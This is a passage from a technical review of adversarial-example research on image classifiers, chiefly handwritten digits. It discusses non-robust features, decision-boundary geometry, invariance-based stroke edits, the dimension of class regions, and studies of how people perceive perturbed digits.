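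This network resisted a single-step attack better than the ordinary network, but the improvement against PGD was too small for the authors to call it robust. If alignment caused robustness, it should have been robust. The authors suggest that a flat model of the manifold protects only against attacks that follow a straight line.

Two properties of the penalty could also explain the result. First, R is a ratio, so training can reduce it by making the network steeper along the manifold without making it flatter in the normal directions. Second, the penalty applies only at the training images, whereas PGD uses gradients from points further away after its first step.

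The paper's picture of an attacked digit shows PGD turning a 2 into a 3. The attacked network was trained with the alignment penalty, and PGD can still fool it, so a readable change to a digit's strokes does not prove that the network is robust. Geyer and colleagues warn that such visual evidence is often subjective and hard to quantify.

### Patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain the effect of adversarial training by the patterns a network uses. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. After shifting f so that its average is zero, they call it useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

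E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

E is the average over the data. A useful feature is robust if this remains true when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation δ within the budget for each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small perturbation can make it misleading. Suppose the scanner left a grey fringe of brightness 0.05 around every 7 and no other digit. The fringe would identify 7s perfectly, but an attack that can change each pixel by up to 0.3 could add or remove it without affecting how anyone reads the digit.

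Ordinary training rewards a network for using features that an attacker can reverse as well as those an attacker can't. Adversarial training discourages it from using the first kind, so an attack on the resulting network has to change something more substantial, such as a loop.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this on photographs, not digits. They attacked each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabeled it as that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

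| Training labels | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, each class always moved to the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. In that set, the visible shape of a cat always had the same wrong label, so a network that learned from shapes would do badly on the test. The network must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps it classify real photographs.

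In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained the features a robust network used. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images was somewhat robust, while one trained on images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features had almost no robustness.

Not every adversarial example need work this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of network weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, because truly useful features should also let a network learn good representations of images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose. On digits, the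 equivalent might be the few pixels where a loop closes, and an attack on these would be hard to classify as either speckle or a stroke edit.

### Deeper dimples

Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelling experiment geometrically, and they say their explanation need not contradict the one based on features. Suppose the first network's boundary lies 1 unit below the cats and 1 unit above the members of another class. The attack pushes each cat down by 2 units, and the experimenters give it that class's label. If the new network develops dimples of the same depth, its boundary passes 1 unit above the displaced cats, which is still 1 unit below the original cats. The new network therefore labels ordinary cats correctly.

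This works for any dimples shallower than 2 units. But it assumes that the new network forms dimples around the displaced images, rather than learning that high images are cats and low ones are not. That rule would not help classify ordinary images, because they all lie at the same height.

The two explanations also differ on what adversarial training changes. Shamir and colleagues argue that the boundary stays much the same but its dimples become deeper. Deeper dimples would increase the distance to the boundary at right angles to the manifold but hardly change the distance along the manifold.

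Their own measurements on ordinary digit networks show how much this could alter the pictures. If the boundary near a digit is flat, at a distance N in the normal directions and T in the tangent ones, the tangent part of the shortest perturbation has a share

N² / (N² + T²)

of its squared length. With N = 1.05 and T = 3.68, this is 7.5%. If adversarial training increased N to 4 and left T unchanged, the share would rise to 54%. The perturbation would look much more like a stroke edit, although the network would respond to strokes exactly as it had before.

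A simplified model by Ilyas and colleagues leads to a similar prediction. It separates two Gaussian clouds with opposite centres, and its gradient is the difference between the centres, divided in each direction by the learned variance. Low-variance directions therefore have a large influence. If the centres differ by 1 in a direction with variance 1 and by 0.1 in a direction with variance 0.01, the gradient has components of 1 and 10 and points about 79 degrees away from the difference between the centres. Adversarial training that multiplies the learned variances by 1.2 and 13.7, as in the earlier example, reduces this angle to about 35 degrees. For digits, the averages of two classes differ mostly in their strokes.

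We therefore can't tell from Mądry and colleagues' pictures which explanation is right. The explanations still differ, because a useful feature has to vary among real images. A pattern at right angles to a flat manifold has the same value in every real image, so it is useless for prediction. Shamir and colleagues associate non-robust features with the off-manifold dimensions, but this can be only loosely true, for example on a curved manifold or in directions where real images vary slightly.

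Two measurements on digits would help to tell the explanations apart:

- Attack ordinary and adversarially trained networks separately in the tangent and normal directions, using the same digits and the same estimate of the manifold. If training only deepens the dimples, the normal distance should grow and the tangent distance should hardly change.
- Gradually turn a 9 into a 7 along the manifold and record where each network changes its answer. Deeper dimples would leave this point almost unchanged. If adversarial training makes the network use different patterns, the point should move by more than it does between two ordinary networks with different starting weights.

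Xiao and colleagues' MNIST results give some support to the deeper-dimples explanation, because adversarial training helped far less against their on-manifold attack than against ordinary PGD. However, that attack allowed such large latent changes that it could have hidden a real increase in the tangent distance.

### Real stroke edits that robust classifiers ignore

A network can also fail by keeping the same output when the true label changes. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for small edits to digits that would change how people read them but not how a classifier labels them. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) extended the study. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5,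 but the robust classifiers still classify it as a 3.

They built such edits without using any classifier's gradients. For an edit with few changed pixels, the method had four steps:

1. Take a digit, such as an 8, and shift, rotate, shear and resize training images of the other digits to find the one that differs from it in the fewest pixels.
2. Mark the pixels whose brightness differs by more than 0.5, and group them into connected regions of change.
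3. Copy different combinations of these regions into the original digit. If the 8 is closest to a 3, one region might open its loops while another only changes the bottom of the digit.
4. Use a generative model to choose the combination that looks most like the new digit.

On average, choosing among the regions halved the number of changed pixels, and successful edits changed 25.9 pixels. Each changed pixel differs from the original by more than 0.5, so the 20-pixel edit has an L2 length between 2.2 and 4.5, similar to the perturbations in Mądry and colleagues' pictures.

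For L-infinity edits, they blended the original with a similar image of another digit and changed each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One author also edited 50 test digits by hand in a program that enforced the limits.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. The researchers counted an edit as successful if at least 70% of the labellers gave it the same new label.

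| Kind of edit | Edits that changed the label for people |
|---|---|
| Few pixels, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% may be too high under this rule. Tramèr and colleagues report that readers kept the original label for 34 of these 100 images and reached no consensus on another 18, which leaves 48 that readers agreed showed a new digit. Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 in their text and 55 in their table. The 55 may be the number of images for which the most common answer was a new digit, since both papers used that looser rule to choose images for testing the classifiers.

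Stroke brightness can explain the large difference between the two L-infinity budgets. With a budget of 0.3, old strokes stay much brighter than new ones. With 0.4, an old white stroke can fall to 0.6 and a new one can rise to 0.4, which makes them closer in brightness. People can then read the image as the new digit even though the old stroke is still there.

### How the classifiers responded

Tramèr and colleagues tested several classifiers on the edits that had changed people's answers. The table shows how often each one gave the same new label as people.

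| Classifier | Few pixels | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained with L-infinity PGD | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained with L2 PGD | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |

The comparison with the ordinary network is less reliable than it looks. The middle column is based on only 21 images, so 33% means 7 images. In the earlier paper, a different ordinary network agreed with people on only 54% of the few-pixel edits and none of the L-infinity ones, about the same as the network trained with L-infinity PGD. Training networks of one design with increasing budgets provided a better control. Their agreement with people fell as the budget grew, and even a training budget below 0.1 made them worse at detecting L-infinity edits than an undefended network.

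A classifier by Zhang and colleagues provably labels 87% of the MNIST test digits correctly and keeps the same label under any perturbation with an L-infinity size of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 12% of the 50 hand-made edits within this limit. On the 100 automated ones, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people 63% of the time.

These failures follow almost directly from the guarantee, because a classifier that always keeps its original answer is wrong whenever an edit changes the true label. People changed their answer on 88% of the hand-made edits, leaving 12% where the classifier could be right, and on 37% of the automated ones, leaving 63%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the wrong behaviour for digits that someone can turn into another digit within the perturbation budget.

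A smaller budget would avoid this but could leave other errors. Suppose that opening a 9's loop is a change of L2 length 4, and that moving its tail, by erasing 16 pixels and drawing 16 others, is a change of length 5.7. A classifier that ignores every change of up to 5.7 also ignores the opened loop, while one that ignores only changes below 4 may misclassify the 9 with the moved tail. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying the images.

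### Why training doesn't prevent this

A classifier that ignores real stroke edits can still do well on MNIST, because few of its digits are only such an edit away from a digit of another class. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task. One number in each example is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. A second number is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the first in almost all the collected data, but the signs agree less reliably outside that data.

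A classifier that uses only the larger number is almost always right on the collected data, and an attack that changes each number by up to 0.99 can't alter its answer. But the attack can reverse the smaller number, which changes the true label. Tramèr and colleagues give a similar example from MNIST: the count of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify 8s but doesn't define what an 8 is.

Varying the misleading feature during training should make the classifier rely on it less. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still agreed with them less often than an undefended network did.

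Jacobsen and colleagues show the same failure on the two spheres, where the true label needs no human judgement. They use a classifier that ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. Changing only those 10 can move a point from the inner sphere exactly onto the outer one, a distance of about 0.7. Both points lie on the data manifold, but the classifier gives them the same label, so it gets the altered point wrong.

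### When a changed answer is correct

Researchers usually measure robustness by comparing a network's prediction with the image's original label. A network is therefore marked wrong if it classifies a 9 as a 7 after an attack has turned it into a clear 7, and marked right if it still classifies a 3 as a 3 after an attack has turned it into a 5. When the allowed perturbations are large enough to change strokes, accuracy under attack is a poor measure of robustness unless someone relabels the altered images.

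The few-pixel edits are the best evidence that a short perturbation can lead from one valid digit to another, because they copy pieces of real digits at nearly full brightness. Whether the edited digits lie on the data manifold depends on which images it includes. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain them, because MNIST images are centred and straightened. A manifold of all handwriting would probably include many of them. The L-infinity edits often contain grey strokes that a pen would not make, but people still read some of them as new digits, so the true label can change off the manifold too.

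Each attacked 9 in pictures like those of Mądry and colleagues could be a clear 7, an ambiguous shape or a recognisable 9. Only a recognisable 9 that the network misclassifies is clearly an adversarial example. The more an attacked digit looks like the one the network predicts, the weaker the case for calling it adversarial. Changing a stroke can still produce an adversarial example if the original digit remains legible, as with the 8 that lost its tail in Stutz and colleagues' experiment.

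## The size of the region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues study how much of pixel space a classifier assigns to each class, whereas most experiments on adversarial examples measure where an attack moves a real image. They propose that a network's region for "cat" extends in so many dimensions that every image lies close to it.

### Sampling a region from noise

They call this region the network's perceptual manifold for a class c, and define it as all the images x for which

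p(c | x) > 0.9

where p is the probability the network gives to c. Despite its name, the region is not a thin surface like the data manifold. The probability changes continuously with the pixels, so any image inside the region has a small ball of images around it that are also inside. In the strict sense, every such region has as many dimensions as pixel space. Salvatore and colleagues measure something looser, namely in how many directions a sample of images from the region spreads out.

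They collect the sample as follows:

1. Fill an image with noise by giving every pixel value a random brightness between 0 and 1.
2. Change the pixels in the direction that raises the log-probability of c fastest, and pull back any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
3. Repeat until the probability of c exceeds 0.9.

This resembles PGD without a norm budget and without a real image to start from.

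They then estimate the dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the sample along its principal directions:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The participation ratio is 3 for three equal variances and 1.4 for variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a "soft count" and corrects its bias when samples are limited. The other estimate compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ^(−d), so the median gap is 3.5% when d is 20 and 0.14% when d is 500. This estimate's results for networks are lower bounds.

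| Network and images | Pixel values | Participation ratio, network's region | Participation ratio, real images | Nearest neighbours, network's region | Nearest neighbours, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR10 | 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 | 500 or more | 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | 412 or more | 21 |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | 20 | 3,450 or more | 45 |
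| Standard network, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | 20 | – | – |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, and the region for a text is the set of images that score at least 0.6 against it. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague description, so a typical photograph of a cat is outside the "cat" region. A string of random letters gave a region with about as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", which suggests that the number of dimensions depends little on the concept.

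The baseline for real images also needs checking, because an earlier paper with two of the same authors gives a very different figure. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) reports a participation ratio of about 260 for a CIFAR10 class. But it also reports that about 98 principal directions explain 90% of the variance, which limits the ratio to at most about 121. The newer figure of 10 is more credible.

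### Eighteen networks

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness. Robust accuracy means accuracy under attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8 steps on the 256-level scale. Networks with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions. These regions were also further from random noise, with the squared L2 distance rising from close to zero to about 600. The paper plots these trends but doesn't give correlation coefficients.

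In the most robust networks, the participation ratio was still about 250 and the nearest-neighbour estimate about 150. Nearly all the sampled images looked like noise, but a few were recognisable. The paper illustrates this with four networks.

| Robust accuracy | Recognisable samples, with participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 43.21% | None (the ten classes range from 1,397 to 3,016) |
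| 60.04% | Dog (307), horse (289) |
| 71.07% | Horse (140), dog (133), deer (80) |

The recognisable animals are good evidence that the most robust networks respond to some of the shapes people respond to. The network in the second row gained 43 points of robust accuracy while its regions still spread in more than a thousand directions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that robustness requires low-dimensional regions. Regions with fewer dimensions also aren't much closer to real images. Even in the most robust networks, the samples' main directions of variation matched those of real images only slightly better than chance.

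The fixed threshold may account for part of the trend. Standard networks often assign real test images a probability of 95% or more, but robust networks assign only 60% to 70% to the ones they classify correctly. A 90% threshold therefore selects ordinary images for a standard network and unusually convincing ones for a robust network. The unusually convincing images are probably further from noise and less varied. Matching the threshold to each network's usual confidence would remove this difference.

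### The distance from a random image to an ellipsoid

To explain why dimension should matter, Salvatore and colleagues work out a simplified case. The region is a solid ellipsoid of d dimensions with a random centre in a pixel space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + ( max{0, √(d/6) − R} )²

The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random brightness values have an average squared difference of 1/6, and moving within the ellipsoid can't reduce that difference in these directions. The second term covers the other d directions. The image is typically √(d/6) from the centre in those directions, and only the part beyond the effective radius R adds to the distance.

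R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's principal radii. In the paper's example, the radii are spread evenly between 6 and 30, so their mean square is 372 and R is about 19.3.

For a 20-dimensional ellipsoid in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR10, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509. The second term is zero because √(20/6) is about 1.8, far less than 19.3. The result is almost the same as the expected squared distance between two random images, 512.

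For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, the first term is zero. The image is typically √512, or 22.6, from the centre, which is 3.3 more than R, so the formula gives a squared distance of about 11. Salvatore and colleagues report about 50, which is more accurate. The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R, but R depends mostly on the long axes, and a random image extends furthest beyond the ellipsoid along the short ones. The squared distance to the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself is about 52.

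In this example, regions with more dimensions are closer, and the squared distance falls by about 90% as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. But an attack within the RobustBench budget can cover a squared distance of at most 3, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is much too far away to reach.

### Dimension and volume

The formula also shows that a region with many dimensions can still be far away if it is small. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 1 has an expected squared distance of about 468, nearly as large as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid's.

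Salvatore and colleagues infer from the gap in dimensions that networks accept exponentially more images than people do, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. However, neither of their dimension estimates depends on the region's size. Halving the contrast of every image in a sample leaves both estimates unchanged but divides the volume of a full-dimensional region by 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵.

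In their own example, they estimated the volume of the standard network's region by treating it as an ellipsoid, then chose the ellipsoid's radii to roughly match that estimate. An ellipsoid with these radii has about 10²⁷⁵ times the volume of the entire pixel space, even though the region lies inside that space.

A classifier with ten classes and no option to answer "none of these" has to divide all of pixel space among them, so each class gets a tenth of the space on average. Real photographs fill almost none of that space. This is true even for a perfectly robust classifier, so large volume alone can't be what makes a network easy to fool. A classifier could still have low confidence in most of that volume.

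*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that the adversarial volume must be very small, since otherwise adding random noise to an image would soon produce an adversarial example. This is reasonable for the immediate surroundings of an image, but it is weak evidence about the total volume. By Ford and colleagues' flat-boundary formula, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 crosses a boundary at a distance of 1 less than once in 10²³ tries, even though half of the space is on the other side. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) found that only fairly strong noise moved all the adversarial images of digits out of the wrong region, so they are not isolated points. The region around the original digits was even more stable.

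### What the starting noise contributes

The starting images are a more serious problem for the measured dimensions. A tiny change to a noise image is enough to make a standard network confident that it shows a cat, so the sampled images are almost the same as the noise they started from. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. Salvatore and colleagues used up to a million samples and obtained about 3,060. By a rough calculation, pure noise would also give a nearest-neighbour estimate of around 450, not far from the 500 they report.

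If the attack started from photographs of other animals, it would again change them very little, so the participation ratio would be low, about that of the photographs themselves. The figure of 3,060 therefore mostly reflects the starting noise.

The two trends across the 18 networks are therefore not independent. The further the search moves an image, the less of the original noise remains, so a more distant region tends to appear lower-dimensional. The secure finding is that standard networks confidently assign classes to images extremely close to random noise, and robust networks do this far less.

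Salvatore and colleagues partly answer this objection by repeating the distance measurement starting from real images. For the class "truck", networks whose regions were far from noise also had regions far from real images of other classes, and the distances from real images were consistently slightly shorter. They did not use these searches to remeasure the dimension.

Fort and colleagues had already measured the dimension of such regions differently, starting from real images. They took a training photograph of a different class, chose several random directions, and searched only the images they could reach by combining those directions. In three-dimensional space, a random line usually misses another line but hits a plane, so the fewer directions the search needs, the more dimensions the target has. For a well-trained CIFAR10 network, fewer than 72 directions were enough to reach a 50%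 probability for any class, which implies that each class's region has more than 3,000 dimensions.

This is better evidence that the regions are large as seen from real photographs. It still doesn't separate a region's dimension from its distance, because the method effectively measures how much of the view from the starting image the region fills, and a nearer region fills more. The trend with robustness was the reverse of the later one. Networks with higher-dimensional regions coped better with random noise and with 15 kinds of image corruption. A region has to extend in many directions to include noisy versions of an image. Fort and colleagues did not test robustness to attacks in that comparison, so both trends may be real.

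People still recognize a cat in a photograph covered with faint noise, so the set of images that people call cats also has full dimension. Salvatore and colleagues compare all the images a network assigns to a class with only clean photographs, which makes the gap between networks and people look larger than it is.

### Consequences for the two positions

If a network's regions extend through most of pixel space, adversarial examples off the data manifold should be abundant, because nearly all of pixel space is off the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues say their theory predicts such examples but is not limited to them. They cite the on-manifold letters and digits of Stutz and colleagues as evidence that leaving the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples.

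The dimensions are too uncertain to determine whether the theory also predicts on-manifold examples. Two flat surfaces at random angles generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. A 3,060-dimensional "cat" region and a 20-dimensional manifold of dogs would meet in an 8-dimensional set of dogs that the network calls cats. If the dog manifold had only 10 dimensions, it would not meet the "cat" region. The angles also aren't random, because training pushes the "cat" region away from photographs of dogs.

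The theory gives no reason to expect perturbations to change a digit's strokes. If the smallest perturbation that reaches a wrong class's region pointed in a random direction, about 0.7% of its squared length would be tangent to the data manifold, assuming a 20-dimensional manifold in a 3,072-dimensional input space.

The theory implies that every wrong class should be nearby, not just the most similar one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found evidence for this. Attacks that aim for a chosen class needed only slightly larger perturbations than attacks that accept any wrong class, and the difference shrank as image resolution increased.

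### Confident noise in digit networks

Salvatore and colleagues did not test handwritten digits, and the dimensions they measured for photographs may not carry over to white strokes on a black background. But the basic observation does carry over. Schott and colleagues had used nearly the same procedure on MNIST in 2018, starting from noise and stopping at a probability of 90%, and both an ordinary digit network and the robust network of Mądry and colleagues became confident about unrecognisable images. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) reports that three digit networks reached 100% confidence for all ten digits in this way, although a few of the images almost looked like a 3, a 4 or a 7.

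ABS, the classifier that Schott and colleagues built from a generative model of each digit, did not become confident about such images, partly because it was designed to add a constant to the score of every class, which evens out the probabilities when no digit fits the image well. Adding such a constant made no difference to ordinary networks.

The robust network of Mądry and colleagues is a difficult case for the theory. It resists most attacks within its L-infinity limit of 0.3, yet it confidently classifies noise as digits. A network can therefore be robust near real digits while still assigning digit classes to images that look nothing like them.

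## What people see in perturbed digits

Much of the evidence for the on-manifold view consists of pictures in which researchers recognised a stroke edit. Several studies have since shown attacked images to people who had no part in making them. Participants' answers depend heavily on whether they are asked to name the digit, say which other digit it resembles, or judge whether someone has altered it.

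### Naming the digit

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, built an attack that completely changes a small number of pixels. At each step, it finds two pixels that would raise the network's output for a chosen wrong digit and lower the total for the other digits, and turns both white. The network classified the image as the chosen digit in 97.1% of attempts, and the successful attacks changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. If all 32 started black, the perturbation would have an L2 length of about 5.7, more than the 4 needed to open a loop.

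The researchers asked 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

| Images | Participants | Recognised as a digit | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 unaltered digits | 74 | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Attacked, up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 184 | 95% | 90% |
| Attacked, more than 14.29% changed | the same 184 | – | 71% |
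| 5,355 attacked digits, with brightness changes of different sizes | 203 | 96% | 95% |

(The groups add up to 461, so some people probably took part more than once.)

Papernot and colleagues didn't ask people whether they noticed the perturbation, so their results don't support their conclusion that people can't perceive it, and 32 white pixels on a black background are easy to see. The results do show that the attack usually left the true label unchanged. The paper doesn't report which wrong digits people chose. If those digits mostly matched the attack's target, some of the attacks probably changed the true label.

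Another version of the attack can only darken pixels, so it has to remove ink. It succeeded in 64.7% of attempts and changed about 28 pixels on average. When the changed pixels were made fully black, people still named the original digit 90.5% of the time. An attack can therefore erase parts of strokes and fool a network while people usually still recognize the original digit.

### Guessing what the network saw

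Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 100 of these attacked digits to 200 people. They told participants that a machine had misclassified each image and asked which of the nine other digits it had been labeled as. They report that 89% of participants chose the machine's label more often than chance, and that participants as a group did so for 73% of the images.

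This is compatible with the earlier result because someone can be certain that an image is a 4 and still think 9 is the next best answer. Papernot and colleagues recorded people's first choice, which determines the true label, whereas Zhou and Firestone ruled that choice out and recorded the second. Zhou and Firestone compare this to seeing that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one.

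The agreement was also much weaker than one would expect from the 89%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found that participants matched the network on 16% of the digits on average, when guessing would give 11.1%. The 89% includes everyone who did better than chance, however slightly. If each participant had a 16% chance of matching the network on each of 100 images, about 89% of them would score above chance, as would about 43% of people guessing at random.

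We would expect an average of 16% if people recognised the network's answer in five or six of the 100 images and guessed the rest. Some images were also easier to decipher than others. In the 2018 preprint, Zhou and Firestone report that 164 participants remained after exclusions. With that many answers per image, about 95% of the images should have shown above-chance agreement if all had been equally easy, but only 73% did.

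How often people agree with a network also depends on which images and answer choices they are shown. In one of Dujmović and colleagues' experiments, people chose one of four labels for each of ten abstract patterns that a network had confidently classified as objects, so chance agreement was 25%. They agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random, but only 28.5% when those labels shared visible features with the pattern. For patterns made to fool a digit network, agreement was at chance when the patterns looked like noise and slightly above chance when they had regular shapes.

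These patterns did not start as real digits, so recognizing them is a different test from recognizing attacked handwriting. The digits Zhou and Firestone used are also unusual, because the attack changed up to 14% of the pixels and often covered important parts of the digit. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher tiny changes spread over every pixel. Their result is therefore little evidence about PGD with a small perturbation budget.

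### Magnified perturbations

In *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) moved ten digits, one of each class, an L2 distance of 1 along the gradient of a network's loss. The results looked the same as the originals. To make the perturbations visible, they multiplied them by ten and added them to the digits again. The 2 lost its bottom right and looked like a 7, the 3 gained strokes that made it look like an 8, and the 6 lost one part and gained another, which made it look like a 5.

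Lyu and colleagues explain these changes with the formula for the gradient. The perturbation is proportional to

Σ (p_c − t_c) · ∇o_c

where p_c is the probability the network gives to digit c, t_c is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, and ∇o_c shows how each pixel affects the network's output for c. Suppose the network gives a 2 a probability of 60% and a 7 a probability of 39%. The perturbation then contains −0.4 times the pattern for 2 and +0.39 times the pattern for 7, so it removes evidence for one digit and adds evidence for the other. If the network's doubts were spread over all nine wrong digits, the perturbation would mix nine patterns and look blurred.

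The explanation depends on these patterns looking like digits, which the pictures are supposed to show. The pictures are also weak evidence by themselves. Only three of the ten digits changed into something the authors thought worth naming. They did not test any readers, and they do not report which digit the network predicted for the 2, the 3 or the 6. A perturbation with an L2 length of 10 is as large as one that fully flips 100 pixels. At the original strength, a stroke pixel that goes from white to black in the magnified picture may have lost only a tenth of its brightness.

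Lyu and colleagues infer that attacks turn digits into other classes "in a very minimal form". The direction of the perturbation may well include such a change, but the image the network received still had the original digit's strokes.

### Averages over many networks

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for shapes by averaging perturbations as well as magnifying them. They reasoned that each network adds its own noise to a perturbation, so averaging over many networks should leave mainly what the perturbations have in common. For MNIST, they trained 100 networks of the same design from different starting weights, used every network to perturb 20 noisy copies of each digit, and averaged the digit's 2,000 perturbations.

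Perturbations of digits can take two kinds of shape. In the "masking effect", the perturbation is a negative of the original digit, so it fades the existing strokes. In the "generation effect", it adds something new. The averaged perturbations of a 1 contained a blurred 4 under one attack and a clear 7 under another.

To measure masking, they reversed the sign of each perturbation and gave the reversed perturbation to another digit network. The table shows how often that network recognised the original digit. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

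| Attack | One network's perturbation | Average over 100 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps, similar to PGD | 18% | 57% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 46% | 44% |
| DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary | 17% | 68% |

Masking differs from the stroke edits that Shamir and colleagues described. A 3 whose strokes are all slightly paler is still a 3, and it may lie close to the manifold if pens sometimes leave pale ink. A perturbation could therefore have a fairly large component tangent to the manifold without opening, closing or moving any stroke.

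Averaging also increases the share of whatever the perturbations have in common. Suppose that 10% of each perturbation's squared length is common to all networks and 90% is specific to one. Averaging 100 of them leaves the common part unchanged but divides the squared length of the specific part by 100. The common part then makes up about 92% of the averaged picture's squared length, compared with 10% in each perturbation that fooled a network.

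Menn and colleagues tested people on photographs, not digits. Participants saw averaged perturbations for 200 photographs, sign-reversed and rescaled for display, and chose among 20 labels. Their average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. This is good evidence that averaged perturbations contain recognisable shapes. The study did not test whether people could recognise anything in a single network's perturbation.

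They also tested which part of the perturbation fools a network. Four networks averaged 81.8% accuracy on the unaltered photographs. Changing only the pixels within the object lowered this to between 32.2% and 37.0%, while changing only the background lowered it to between 60.6% and 69.0%, even though the objects covered less area than the backgrounds. This is much stronger evidence about causes than a picture, but it shows only that the location of the changes matters, not whether their shape does, because the changes within the object include all the speckle that falls on it. Shuffling the same changes within the object would have separated the effect of shape from that of location.

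### When people change their answer

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed that an attack can also change what people see. They attacked photographs of animals and showed people each result for a fifth of a second. When a robust network guided the attack at an L2 budget of 30 (an average change of about 0.08 per pixel value), about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. At the larger budget, researchers therefore can't assume that the original label is still correct.

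Some images have no single true label. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used a diffusion model to generate digits that classifiers scored as ambiguous or labelled differently, and collected 116,715 answers on 19,943 of them from 246 people. People disagreed about more than half of the images. Each image got only about six answers, so one slip could make it look ambiguous. But slips don't explain all of the disagreement, because a network tuned on part of one person's answers predicted the rest about five percentage points better than a network tuned to the group.

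### What looking can settle

People can easily see strong speckle on an MNIST digit. The background is black, so grey marks scattered across it show that the image is not an ordinary scan. Papernot and colleagues also found a difference with a simple calculation. The squared differences between neighbouring pixels always added up to more in their attacked digits than in clean ones.

A clean-looking background is weak evidence that a digit is unperturbed. Kumar (2018), *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, treated each digit as a 28 by 28 table of numbers and split it into simple patterns of decreasing strength. The weakest patterns contribute almost nothing to a clean digit, but speckle strengthens them. A test based on this difference detected every attacked digit in the experiment when the attack could change pixels by 0.01 or more. It also flagged about 10% of clean digits.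 A change of 0.01 is less than three steps on a 256-level grey scale, which few people would notice.

People can also decide whether a perturbation has changed which digit an image shows. Handwritten digits don't have a label set by a drawing program, so human judgement is the best available definition of their true label. Comparing the original and attacked images at normal contrast can show which stroke changed, if the change is large enough to see.

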